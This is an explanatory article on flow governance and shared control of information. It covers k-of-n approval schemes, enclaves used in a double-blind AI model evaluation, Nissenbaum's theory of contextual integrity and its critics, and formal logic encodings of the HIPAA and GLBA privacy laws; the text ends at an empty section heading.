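# Flow governance: requiring several parties' approval to compute on AI models and data

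## What flow governance is and what problem it answers

Flow governance is a guarantee to each party with a stake in some information that others will use it only in agreed ways. The term comes from research on privacy technology, where an *information flow* is the passing of information from one party to another, including any computation on the way. Examples are a letter sent by post and a hospital letting researchers compute averages over its patient records. Most schemes use shared control, which means nobody can run a computation on the information until several parties have consented. A physical lock, a mathematical technique or a computer chip makes that rule hard to get around.

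Testing commercial AI models shows why anyone would want flow governance. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a language model that Google DeepMind keeps on its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI as a nonprofit to press for outside audits of AI companies. The test questions were also private and came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never put to any model. AVERI used them to check whether the model would give dangerous answers on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

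A test like this loses its value once the developer has the questions. They can end up in the training data, by design or by accident, and the model then scores well because it has already seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which describes the AVERI test, cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

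Google DeepMind had its own reason to hold back, because anyone with a copy of a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run or alter the model without asking the company that trained it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They add that developers and governments increasingly see stolen weights as a national security problem as well as a commercial one.

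Evaluating an AI model has usually required either the evaluator to hand over its questions or the developer to hand over its weights, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes. Mostly the evaluator handed over its questions, sending them to the model through an interface on the developer's own computers. Some developers promise certain customers that they keep no record of what passes through that interface, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could check such a promise. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI were evidently wary too, since they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from it.

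### Three problems with handing information over

Dilemmas like this also occur far outside AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces them to three underlying problems.

The *copy problem* is the root of the other two. Once someone shares information, the recipient has a copy, and the sender has no technical control over what the recipient does with it. Contracts and laws may punish misuse afterwards, but they don't prevent it. With AI models, the loss of control can be complete. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) observes that a lab that publishes a model's weights can neither see how people use the model nor stop a dangerous use.

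The *bundling problem* is that it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others. The standard example is showing a driving licence at the door of a bar. The doorman only needs to know whether the person is old enough, but the licence reveals everything else printed on it, including height and eye colour. The person could cut out the date of birth to hide the rest, but no doorman would accept it, because he trusts the date for being on the same card as a photograph he can compare with the person's face. Similarly, an AI evaluator who asks for a model's weights wants only the model's answers to a list of questions, but the weights contain everything the model can do.

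A trusted third party could look at everything and report only what each side needs. This creates the *recursive oversight problem*: the overseer would know more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so someone would have to oversee the overseer. Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary for AI evaluations and note that it needs no new technology. But the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased, and developers would have to give up some control over the process, which they have little reason to do while evaluations remain voluntary.

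Bluemke and colleagues later added an *edit problem*. Whoever stores information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient may have no way to tell. For example, a company could let auditors test one version of a model and sell another.

The usual interface to a commercial model addresses the copy and bundling problems for the developer, who keeps the weights and releases only the model's answers. It doesn't address them for the evaluator, who has to send questions to the developer. Protecting both sides requires a way to compute on information without giving anyone else a usable copy. In 2020, Trask and colleagues thought technical tools could reduce the harm from copying but never truly solve the copy problem.

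### Five components, and the question that four of them leave open

Trask and his co-authors gave the name *structured transparency* to the aim of allowing agreed uses of information while preventing others. People pursued this aim long before it had a name. A secret ballot lets voters state a preference without exposing them to intimidation, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The framework has five components, and not every situation needs all of them.

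- *Input privacy* means that someone can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope.
- *Output privacy* means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs.
- *Input verification* means that the recipient can check that the information came from a source they trust, which is the job of a signature on a letter.
- *Output verification* means that the recipient can check the processing itself, as a tax auditor checks that a company's payments followed the tax code.
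- *Flow governance* means that the people with a stake in the information have a guarantee about its use.

Under the 2020 paper's definition, flow governance exists when each party "with concern/standing over how information should be used" has guarantees that the flow will preserve the intended use. A party can have standing without possessing the information. In one of the paper's examples, smart electricity meter readings can reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching. Consumer groups or privacy organisations could share control over the readings with the energy companies, even though these groups neither produced the data nor want to analyse them. The definition does not specify the kind of guarantee, so legal devices such as escrow count, as does a cipher that makes the forbidden act impossible.

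Flow governance is a separate component because the other protections may not last if one party can change the system alone. Suppose a developer's machine can process an evaluator's questions without revealing them to the developer's staff, and releases only an overall score. Suppose the evaluator can also confirm which model was tested and which program calculated the score. This setup provides input privacy, output privacy and both kinds of verification. But if the developer can replace the program without asking anyone, the new version could write every question to a file. The evaluator is protected only until the developer decides to change the program. The setup doesn't settle, in the words of Trask and colleagues, "what authority can *modify* the flow", which is the question flow governance addresses.

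Even very strong cryptography can leave the same gap. *Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on data while they remain encrypted, so a company can do useful work on records it cannot read. But ordinarily one person holds the secret that decrypts the records, and alone decides whether they stay private. A lesson from OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, calls this unilateral governance. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes two alternatives. Under consensus governance, every holder must agree, so each has a veto. Under a threshold scheme, usually written *k-of-n*, any group of a fixed number k of the n named parties can act together.

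Requiring consensus protects the most reluctant member, but one lost password or stubborn participant can stop everything. A threshold rule, which requires only k approvals, tolerates absences but also lets k members who conspire do as they like. Members may also vote on the rules themselves. In OpenMined's description, a sufficient majority can run a computation, decrypt a result or admit a new holder, which in effect lets it change who governs.

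### Where the requirement for approval can sit

Banks have long used a simple version of shared control for safe-deposit boxes, which need two different keys to open, one held by the customer and one by the bank. Under OCC's *Consigned Items and Other Customer Services* (1998), a handbook from the US regulator of national banks, examiners check that the bank keeps its key under absolute control and refuses to look after customers' keys. The customer need not tell the bank what is inside. Without the customer's consent, the bank needs a court order to open the box, although the handbook's checklist also provides for drilling it open when the rent goes unpaid.

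The lock controls the opening of the box but not what happens afterward, and this limit matters for digital information. Anyone who gets a document out can photocopy it, which brings back the copy problem.

A digital system can put the requirement for approval in three different places, and they differ in how well they cope with this.

The nearest equivalent to the deposit box is to control the key that unlocks the asset. An *encryption key* is a secret number used to scramble data and to make it readable again. Without the right key, a stolen copy of the scrambled file is useless. A group can divide the key so that no member holds all of it and a quorum must cooperate to unlock the file. This can take little computation even when the asset is enormous, because the calculations involve only the key. It shares the deposit box's weakness, which is that whoever receives the unlocked file has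 all of it.

Another possibility is to divide the asset itself. Each party holds a piece that reveals nothing alone, and the parties compute on their pieces together without ever reassembling the original. This is called *secure multi-party computation*. Every new computation needs the holders to take part again, so they approve each use rather than a single unlocking. In OpenMined's example, someone splits a photo collection between several cloud storage companies, which could still provide services on the photos although none of them could view one. OpenMined calls this a solution to the problem of overseeing the overseer. That seems right only if the companies do not all collude to put the pieces back together, a condition OpenMined includes in its example. The method also takes more resources, since the holders must exchange a large volume of messages as they compute.

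The approval requirement can also apply to the code. The asset stays whole, in a protected place, and only programs that the right people have read and approved may run on it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how the video site Dailymotion worked this way with outside researchers. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers *mock assets*, invented stand-ins, to help them write their code. The researchers submitted a program with an explanation of what it would measure. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal, then let the program run on the real data. The results showed that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

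Only Dailymotion had a secret in that exchange, so its own server was a reasonable place to run the computation. AVERI and Google DeepMind each had a secret, so they needed a place neither could look inside. An *enclave* is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Two parties can each send a private asset into it and take out only the result they agreed on. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware identifying exactly which software an enclave is running. Each party can check this before sending anything in. In the AVERI test, the weights and the questions both went into an enclave on Google's cloud, the code ran after both sides had approved it, and neither side saw the other's asset.

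### Means and ends

Flow governance does not determine which uses people ought to approve. In their 2020 paper, Trask and colleagues separated this question of ends from the question of means. The designers of an election, for instance, have to decide on ends, such as that officials count every vote, that the public learns the totals and that nobody learns how a neighbour voted. They then choose means, such as a secret ballot, to achieve them. The paper deals almost entirely with means. For ends, it cites *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its social context.

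A system can therefore enforce a flow perfectly and still do harm. The paper gives the example of a malicious company that trains an algorithm on people's online activity under flawless encryption. No person sees an individual record and the outputs identify no one, but the company uses what it has learned to manipulate the same people. Whoever designs the flow decides what counts as the ideal one, and according to the paper, one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

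Flow governance requires deciding who gets to approve. For especially sensitive models, Bluemke and colleagues suggest schemes that could give control to funding bodies or to groups that protect vulnerable people, and each choice would favour different projects. The same problem arises in AI audits. Bucknall and colleagues criticise earlier audit designs for protecting the developer and neglecting the evaluator, including one in which the model's owner must view and approve all of the audit code. A company could use that power to stop someone from stealing its weights, but it could also use it to reject an embarrassing question. In defence of the veto, audits are currently voluntary, so a developer without one would probably not take part at all. That is a fair point about bargaining power, but the veto still gives the company being audited a say over how it is audited.

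### Five questions for any system of shared control

We can compare a bank vault and an AI enclave by asking the same questions about each, though they have little in common as objects.

- *Who must approve?* For the deposit box it is the customer and the bank. The people whom the information describes may have no vote, even where they have the most at stake.
- *What enforces the approval?* It may be a contract, a lock, mathematics or hardware, and the important difference is whether breaking the rule is merely punishable or actually difficult.
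- *Who must the parties still trust?* An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against them. In the AVERI test the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on Google's services to check the attestation increased the trust that the evaluator had to place in the company.
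- *What does it cost?* Computing time is the obvious expense and can be a small one: the same authors put it at under 5% for their enclave. They found the legal agreements and the reading of code a greater burden.
- *How does it fail?* Holders can collude, lose their keys or refuse to cooperate, and a reviewer can approve a program without understanding it. Some systems also have an official way round the lock, like the bank's drill, and then it matters who may order its use.

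## Contextual integrity, a theory of which information flows are appropriate

Several parties need a way to decide which uses of information to agree on before they can hold one another to them. Contextual integrity is meant to provide one by judging a flow of information against the norms of its social setting. Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of information technology at Cornell Tech, developed the theory over about twenty years, starting from a puzzle that most earlier writers on privacy had overlooked.

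### Privacy in public

In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM database called Lotus Marketplace: Households. They planned to sell marketers the names, addresses, ages, marital status, household incomes and buying tendencies of about 120 million people in the United States. Some of this data was inferred. An estimated 30,000 people wrote to protest. The companies dropped the product in January 1991, but their executives blamed bad publicity and insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. They had planned to use only public-domain information, none of it intimate.

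Nissenbaum (1998) observed in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* that the leading theories of privacy offered little support for the protesters' objections. Philosophers had written mostly about keeping the state out of citizens' lives, or about protecting a private sphere of home, family and intimate facts. A company that collected ordinary facts in public was not the state and did not intrude on that private sphere. There was no agreed account of what was wrong with the Lotus database, and by 1998 other companies were going well beyond it.

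Some also argued that such people had no claim at all. Someone who walks downtown in a red sweater has shown it to everyone there. Asking passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or never mention it would be unreasonable, because it would restrict their freedom for the sake of a trivial fact. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument because it usually ended the discussion. American judges relied on it too. In 1992 a federal appeals court approved of tax agents who had pieced together documents that a man had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide. The court reasoned that he had accepted the risk of someone deciphering the strips when he put them out with the rubbish.

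Nissenbaum replies that the argument was persuasive only while observers were scattered and forgetful. One stranger sees a man buying three cases of wine, a second overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a third sees him on a march for gay rights. Each learns little about him, but a database that combines their observations and keeps them indefinitely gives a picture of him that none of them had. Public records changed in a similar way. Anyone could read them, but the effort of travelling to a courthouse and copying them out protected people until computers removed it.

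### Why not secrecy or control?

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that people give up no privacy when information about them flows in ways that everyone expects, as when a tenant gives a landlord details of her finances or a citizen tells the tax office what he earns. A common definition instead equates privacy with secrecy, so that people lose some of it whenever anyone learns something about them. She argues that this puts privacy in a hopeless position, because almost everything useful, from medical care to public safety, requires information to move, and privacy would nearly always have to give way. She chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, while words like "share" and "disclose" carry assumptions.

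Under the other popular definition, people have privacy when they control who learns what about them. The legal scholar Charles Fried defended a version of this definition, and the privacy policies that websites ask visitors to accept are also based on it. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that better drafting can fix these policies. A policy that described every transfer of data would be too long for anyone to read, and one short enough to read would leave out details that matter, such as which business partners receive the data. Patients also sign consent forms that they don't fully understand. She thinks this works in medicine because patients are relying on doctors' training, licensing boards and professional codes, whereas people who click "I agree" online have no such safeguards behind their consent.

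*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes consent as one of the theory's many conditions for passing information from one person to another, and describes treating privacy as only a matter of consent as a mistake.

### From two norms to five parameters

The first full statement of the theory, Nissenbaum (2004), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, describes two kinds of norm. *Norms of appropriateness* govern what type of information people may reveal or ask for in a setting, and *norms of distribution* govern where it may go afterwards. Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the difference. People tell a doctor about their bodies and a financial adviser about their investments, and would find it odd to do the reverse. Friends may tell each other nearly everything, so their norms of appropriateness are loose, but a friend who repeats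 it all to a third person has broken a norm of distribution. Contextual integrity requires respect for both kinds of norm everywhere. Zimmer notes that it is inappropriate to ask a stranger's name even in the middle of Times Square.

Nissenbaum took the idea of separate settings from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different principles. A society might allocate medical care by need and prizes by merit. He considered it a kind of tyranny when success in one sphere, such as making money, brings advantages in all the others. Nissenbaum applied this to information, arguing that facts people give up in one sphere, under its rules, can become a source of power over them in another. She concluded that public surveillance is unjust and can even be tyrannical.

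A *context* is a social domain such as healthcare, education, politics or family life, with its own roles, activities and purposes. The definition gained practical importance in 2012, when the Obama White House proposed a Privacy Bill of Rights that included "respect for context". Some companies interpreted "context" as whatever business model a firm had adopted. Nissenbaum objected that this would let a company set its own norms by announcing what it wanted to do with the data. She also denies that the internet is a context, because people bank, worship, study and see friends there, and the norms of each activity still apply.

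Later versions of the theory replace the two kinds of norm with a single form that has five *parameters*. A complete description of a flow gives a value for each:

- the *subject*, the person whom the information is about;
- the *sender*;
- the *recipient*;
- the *information type*, such as a diagnosis, a school grade or a salary;
- the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes.

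When someone applies for a mortgage, for example, the applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the information type is the contents of a credit report, and the transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver. The parties are described by their roles, which affect whether the flow is appropriate. A credit report that is appropriate to send to a bank considering a loan may not be appropriate to send to the applicant's neighbour.

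Nissenbaum compares the transmission principle, the condition under which information may flow, to a sluice gate. Information may pass in confidence, by sale, in exchange for similar information, or because the law demands it. Where the condition is consent, someone other than the subject may give it. A parent may consent for a child, and under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution the police need a warrant from a judge, who must first see probable cause. Rules of shared control are also transmission principles, including "only if the hospital and the patients' association both approve" and any k-of-n threshold.

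The list makes it easier to spot what a new technology has changed. Street cameras collect the same type of information that anyone on the street could already see, as their defenders say. But they remove the old transmission principle, reciprocity, because passers-by could see who was looking at them and can't see who is watching through a camera.

### A diagnosis on the move

Suppose a woman tells her new family doctor that she has heart disease. She is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information type is a diagnosis, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Nobody would object to this flow. OpenMined's *Conference Talk Summary* of a lecture by Nissenbaum notes that it is one-way, because patients don't expect to hear about the doctor's health in return.

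The doctor then passes the diagnosis to a heart specialist. The sender and the recipient are both new, but patients accept that doctors consult specialists when treatment calls for it, so the flow still fits the norms of healthcare. Telling the woman's employer would violate those norms. Changing any one of the referral's five parameters can turn it from an acceptable flow into a breach.

| What changes | The resulting flow | Verdict |
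|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The doctor sends the woman's diagnosis to the specialist, in confidence, for her treatment | Acceptable |
| Subject | The doctor sends her husband's diagnosis, which has no bearing on her case | Breach |
| Sender | A neighbour who found out about the diagnosis sends it to the specialist | Breach |
| Recipient | The doctor sends the diagnosis to her employer | Breach |
| Information type | The doctor tells the specialist what she earns | Breach |
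| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the diagnosis to the specialist, who is looking for customers | Breach |

A single change can also make an inappropriate flow appropriate. If the woman wants lighter duties at work and signs a request for the doctor to write to her employer, few people would object to the doctor sending the employer the same diagnosis. The doctor could also write only that she must not lift heavy loads, which gives the employer the information it needs without revealing the disease. A blanket rule about "medical data" or "sharing with employers" would get some of these cases wrong because it is based on only one parameter.

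The verdicts depend on familiar norms. Nissenbaum admits that she draws many of her examples from the contemporary United States, and her theory allows other societies to divide social life differently and have other norms.

### When a new practice breaks an old norm

Under contextual integrity, an information flow that breaks an established norm is a violation on its face. Examples include a priest repeating a confession to an outsider, or a census bureau giving its raw records to the immigration authorities. Treating every such violation as final would rule out almost every innovation, including welcome ones such as online search and cheap new ways of keeping in touch. Nissenbaum therefore only presumes that the established norm is right, and defenders of the new practice can try to rebut that presumption.

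They have to do so on three levels. The first is the interests of the people affected: who gains, who loses, and whether power shifts between them. The second is ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. The third is the purposes of the context itself, a level that sets the theory apart from most of its rivals.

Suppose employers want to buy medical records so they can hire the people most likely to stay healthy. Patients stand to lose jobs and suffer embarrassment, while employers stand to gain a healthier workforce, and people could argue at length over whose interests should prevail. The purposes of healthcare give a firmer answer. Patients who fear that an employer will learn their diagnosis may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid them altogether. This harms their own health and possibly that of people around them, which defeats the purpose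 of healthcare. Nissenbaum similarly defends the secret ballot because it protects both voters from intimidation and democracy itself, which depends on people voting as they really wish.

The purposes of a context can also justify sharing information against the wishes of the person it describes. One aim of healthcare is to prevent contagion, so the theory may support telling public health officials about an infection even if the patient would rather keep it private. It is therefore sometimes a mistake for a system of shared control to give every data subject a veto.

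### Testing the parameters on the public

The theory makes testable claims about what people expect. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, published the results of two large surveys in 2016 and 2017. Both were *factorial vignette studies*, in which participants judge short descriptions of situations and researchers vary several details of the descriptions independently. Comparing the answers shows how much each detail affects people's judgement.

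*Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017) tested the idea that nobody has a privacy interest in a record that is open to all. It compared getting the same kind of information from a data broker, from online government records, or by asking the person directly. Participants' judgements depended strongly on how the information was obtained, according to passages quoted by Diamantis in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), an article otherwise hostile to the theory. Participants under 35 were more critical of getting information from brokers or online records than of asking the person. Women objected more than men to the use of marital status in job applications. Nissenbaum reports in her own summary that people had strong expectations even for information about whether someone had voted in the last election, which is public record. She adds that when a description left out one of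 the five parameters, people could interpret it differently.

This is good evidence against the red-sweater argument as an account of what people expect. It doesn't show whether their expectations are justified, and Martin and Nissenbaum call popular opinion only one of the things that determine which expectations are legitimate. The differences by age and sex are also awkward for a theory stated in terms of a single norm for each context.

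The surveys also don't show that five parameters are enough. In the 2016 study, people considered commercial use of information inappropriate even when the subject had disclosed it willingly, which suggests that they care about what the recipient does with it. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped put the theory into formal logic, has urged Nissenbaum to add *use* as a sixth parameter. By 2019 she was increasingly inclined to agree, partly because a company that isn't allowed to receive another company's data can sometimes get it by buying that company. The lack of a use parameter is a substantial gap for flow governance, because the parties want a guarantee about use.

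### Bad norms and disputed contexts

A theory that starts from existing norms may protect bad ones. Nissenbaum argues that an established norm usually represents a compromise a society has already reached between many interests, and so deserves the benefit of the doubt. She anticipates the objection that norms often survive because they suit the powerful, and hopes that weighing interests, values and purposes will expose such cases. She now says evaluators can do this weighing without first finding an older practice to compare with the new one.

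The theory allows criticism of old norms, which answers part of the objection. But people usually start an evaluation because somebody has broken a norm, so an unjust practice that everyone follows usually doesn't prompt one. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel makes this point about technologies that deepen existing inequalities without violating any norms. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who study how people interact with computers, add that vulnerable people often have no say in what counts as normal.

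Contexts can also overlap. A company doctor works both in healthcare and for the employer, and the norms of the clinic and the workplace conflict over who may hear of an employee's heart condition. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) offers no general rule for resolving such conflicts. She recommends deciding case by case and accepts that some conflicts may be intractable.

In other cases the parties disagree about which context they are in. Nissenbaum compares using a search engine to doing research in a library, where readers expect the staff to keep their borrowing confidential. Diamantis points out that Google could just as well describe its users as customers of a service, or as an audience that it sells to advertisers. The advertisers and the websites in the search results might describe them in still other ways. The sociologist James Rule doubts that conscientious analysts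 with the same facts would always reach the same conclusion.

Nissenbaum objects to the companies' readings of "respect for context" because a business model is not a context. By the same reasoning, Google's plans for making money can't settle what searching is for. This rules out the most self-serving descriptions, but people can still honestly disagree, including the experts in each field whom she would ask to help identify the norms.

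### Data that mean nothing yet

Suppose now that the woman's doctor has kept the diagnosis confidential. She wears a fitness tracker, and an insurer buys the tracker company's data on her weight, activity and habits and uses it to predict that she has heart disease. The insurer now has something very close to a diagnosis, even though nobody has passed one on.

Nissenbaum describes such cases as a *data food chain*, in which analysts derive higher-order data from lower-order data, as larger animals live on smaller ones. For example, the American retailer Target inferred from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that obtaining data properly doesn't entitle a company to whatever it can infer from them, though companies commonly assume it does. If norms keep a pregnancy or a heart condition from a company, they also prohibit the company from finding it out by statistics.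 She compares this to fertiliser, arguing that the right to buy a bomb's ingredients doesn't justify allowing the bomb. The US government responded to that risk by proposing that large buyers of the ingredient register, so a norm about the product came to restrict its components.

Contextual integrity works when the data already mean something to people. Nissenbaum calls the lowest-level data *data primitives*, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a reading from a motion sensor or a pair of satellite coordinates. People don't have norms about electrical pulses as they do about pregnancy. Yet data primitives can be revealing. Readings from the systems that control lighting and temperature in large buildings can show where people are and, with a list of office numbers, probably who they are. One manufacturer of these systems insisted to researchers that privacy had nothing to do with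 its product because it recorded only light, heat and movement.

Nissenbaum concedes that her theory has no direct answer here, but she argues that the alternatives, consent and secrecy, do no better. A person who consents to the collection of gyroscope readings hasn't made a meaningful choice without knowing what they might reveal, and analysts have used data of this kind to look for signs of a personality disorder. Someone who defends secrecy can't explain why a particular reading deserves protection without saying what it means. Nissenbaum instead proposes, as principles, that companies should open their inferences to inspection, answer for the results, and bear the burden of showing that they do no harm. These are sensible policies, but they aren't part of the theory's five parameters and don't fix the problem with them.

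The difficulty affects shared control because the parties often approve a computation rather than a transfer, and the output may be a type of information that nobody had in mind when they contributed the inputs. For example, approval for a hospital to compute on step counts shouldn't count as approval to produce a list of people with weak hearts.

### The theory in court

Despite these difficulties, most legal scholars who use the theory do so without complaint. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, found 151 legal publications since 2019 that mention contextual integrity, and only ten criticised it and chose another framework. Diamantis objects to judges adopting the theory as law, arguing that even neutral judges would end up shrinking privacy protection because the theory favours whoever can afford the best lawyers.

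The argument begins with the final weighing, in which judges would have to consider freedom, democracy, efficiency, security, wealth and other values that have no ranking or settled meaning, so they could defend almost any result. A vague and complicated test favors the side that can spend more on lawyers, and in privacy cases the company usually has more money, technical experts and practice than the individual.

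Diamantis gives the example of a clever lawyer arguing that if Google resembles a public library, it may follow the library's other norms too. A library asks for proof of identity before it issues a card, so Google could demand a driving licence before allowing a search, and could even say that anonymous users were violating *its* privacy. A defender of the theory can answer that a library checks identities largely because it lends books and wants them back, while a search engine lends nothing, so the purpose behind the norm is missing. But someone would have to win that argument in court, which supports Diamantis's point about resources.

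The more serious worry is that norms can erode over time. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but a wrongly allowed practice spreads, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm against which judges measure the next one. A company could also avoid court by changing its practices too gradually for anyone to object. Precedent would help little, since a ruling about one context offers little guidance on another. In her 2010 book, which Diamantis quotes, Nissenbaum admits that the framework seems to have no buffer against such slow change, and hopes that the robustness of social contexts will limit it.

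Her later view that evaluators need no older practice for comparison lets them challenge a norm after it has settled in, but it doesn't remove the presumption in the norm's favor. Diamantis suggests three stronger remedies: describing each context from one party's point of view (presumably the consumer's), ranking the values, or banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places, even if people get used to them. Each would make the theory more predictable but less contextual, and Diamantis wonders whether the result should still be called contextual integrity. Diamantis also grants that every rival may be worse. Under the prevailing American approach, for example, companies can do nearly anything they disclose in their terms of service.

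The objection is weaker when the parties write down the permitted uses in advance and need one another's consent to change them. Even if expectations drift, the written rule stays the same until the required parties vote to change it. The imbalance of power then matters most when they draft the rule.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Nissenbaum's theory is about personal information. Structured transparency also covers company secrets, including the weights of AI models, and some of her theory applies to those too.

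Four of the five parameters apply easily to flow governance. The AVERI test of Google DeepMind's model had identifiable senders, a recipient, types of information (questions and weights) and a transmission principle, which was that both sides approved the code. Nissenbaum's rejection of the choice between secret and public also applies. A developer that lets an evaluator put agreed questions to its model has not given up its secrets, just as a patient who talks to a doctor has not. The idea that a context has purposes is useful too. An audit is meant to find out whether a system is safe, and a company's veto over embarrassing questions works against that.

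The subject parameter doesn't apply to model weights, because weights don't describe anybody. The exception is when a model has memorised facts about people from its training data, and there the original theory applies. Without a subject, many of the reasons for caring about privacy disappear, including shame, autonomy and the freedom to form one's own identity. A company's claim to its weights rests instead on investment, competition and sometimes public safety. Those can be good reasons, but calling them privacy gives them unwarranted moral force.

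The theory's presumption in favour of established norms is also doubtful here. Medical confidentiality has had centuries to become a reasonable compromise, but the customs of AI evaluation are a few years old, and developers, who own the systems, have largely set them. Deferring to these customs would mean siding with developers, so only the theory's weighing of interests, values and purposes is of much use.

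Exposure also affects personal information and company secrets differently. Nissenbaum denies that people lose all claim to a fact about themselves once others have seen it. But trade secrets, as she noted in 1998, are legally protected only if their owners take adequate steps to keep them from the public. A person whose address is in a public register can still object to what a data broker does with it, but a developer that has published its model's weights can rely only on whatever licence terms it can enforce.

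A leaked diagnosis often starts to cause harm as soon as an employer or insurer knows it. But a recipient learns very little from holding a file of model weights, and the danger comes from running or altering the model. An agreement about weights therefore has to specify what the recipient may do with them, so it needs the use parameter that Datta proposed.

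## Privacy norms written as rules a machine can check

Once several parties have agreed which uses of their information are appropriate, someone has to check each new request against the agreement. A committee can do this for a single evaluation of an AI model, but not for a hospital that sends out records all day, so researchers have tried to automate the judgement. Some have translated privacy rules into formal logic, which a program can check against a record of who sent what to whom. Others have asked language models whether a flow of information is appropriate. Logical checks are dependable, but they can't determine why a doctor sent a letter. Language models can produce a judgement about that, but they often leak information that they would label private if asked.

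### Senders, roles and messages

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) puts part of Nissenbaum's theory into logic. In its model, people and organisations act in roles, such as doctor or patient, and send one another messages. A message contains attributes of a subject, such as a woman's diagnosis, which the recipient then knows. The model records this knowledge in triples, so (specialist, woman, diagnosis) means that the specialist knows the woman's diagnosis. A *trace* is the whole history, a sequence of states of who knows what and the actions that lead from one state to the next. A privacy policy sorts the possible traces into those that respect privacy and those that don't.

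The rules come in two kinds. A *positive norm* allows a message to pass *if* some condition holds, and a *negative norm* allows it *only if* some condition holds. HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, has both. One of its positive norms allows a doctor to disclose a patient's information for treatment. One of its negative norms requires a doctor to get the patient's authorisation before disclosing psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions.

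A message is lawful when at least one positive norm permits it and it breaks none of the negative norms. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, write this as a formula:

maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient and m the message. Each φ⁺ is a positive norm and each φ⁻ a negative one, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A hospital complies if maysend is true whenever it sends a message. A message that violates a negative norm is forbidden even if it satisfies a positive one. For example, a therapist who sends notes to a colleague for treatment satisfies a positive norm, but still breaks the law if the patient had to authorise it and didn't.

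### One clause, symbol by symbol

The 2006 logic had no way to express the purpose of a message. DeYoung and his co-authors added one, along with deadlines in real time and rules that refer to themselves. With purposes available, they could translate HIPAA's clause on treatment, §164.506(c)(2), as four conditions joined by "and" (slightly simplified here):

activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂))

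Here q is the subject, t is the attribute in the message, and u is the purpose. The sign ∈ means "is a kind of". The woman with heart disease whose family doctor refers her to a specialist satisfies all four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | In the referral |
|---|---|---|
| activerole(p₁, covered-entity) | The sender is currently acting as an organisation or person the law covers | The family doctor writes as her doctor |
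| activerole(p₂, provider(q)) | The recipient is currently acting as a health care provider for the subject | The specialist is treating her |
| t ∈ phi | The attribute is a kind of protected health information | The message contains her diagnosis |
| u ∈ treatment(p₂) | The purpose is a kind of treatment by the recipient | The specialist needs the diagnosis to treat her heart |

If the doctor writes to her employer instead, the second condition fails. If the doctor sells the diagnosis to a specialist who wants customers, the fourth condition fails, provided that someone enters the real purpose into the program.

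Other clauses depend on what happened earlier. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US law on financial privacy, a bank may not pass a customer's personal information to an unaffiliated company unless it first gave the customer a chance to object. The logic handles this with an operator S, for "since". The formula φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some past moment and φ has been true from then until now. The bank's duty becomes:

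(the customer has sent no objection) S (the bank sent a notice, at least c days ago)

The waiting time c is there because a notice sent a minute before the disclosure would give nobody a real chance to object. A program that can see the bank's messages can check the whole condition.

Privacy rules can also require future actions. A hospital may list an unconscious patient in its directory without asking, but must offer the patient a chance to object as soon as that becomes practicable. No program can confirm at the time of listing that the hospital will later make this offer.

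### Weak and strong compliance

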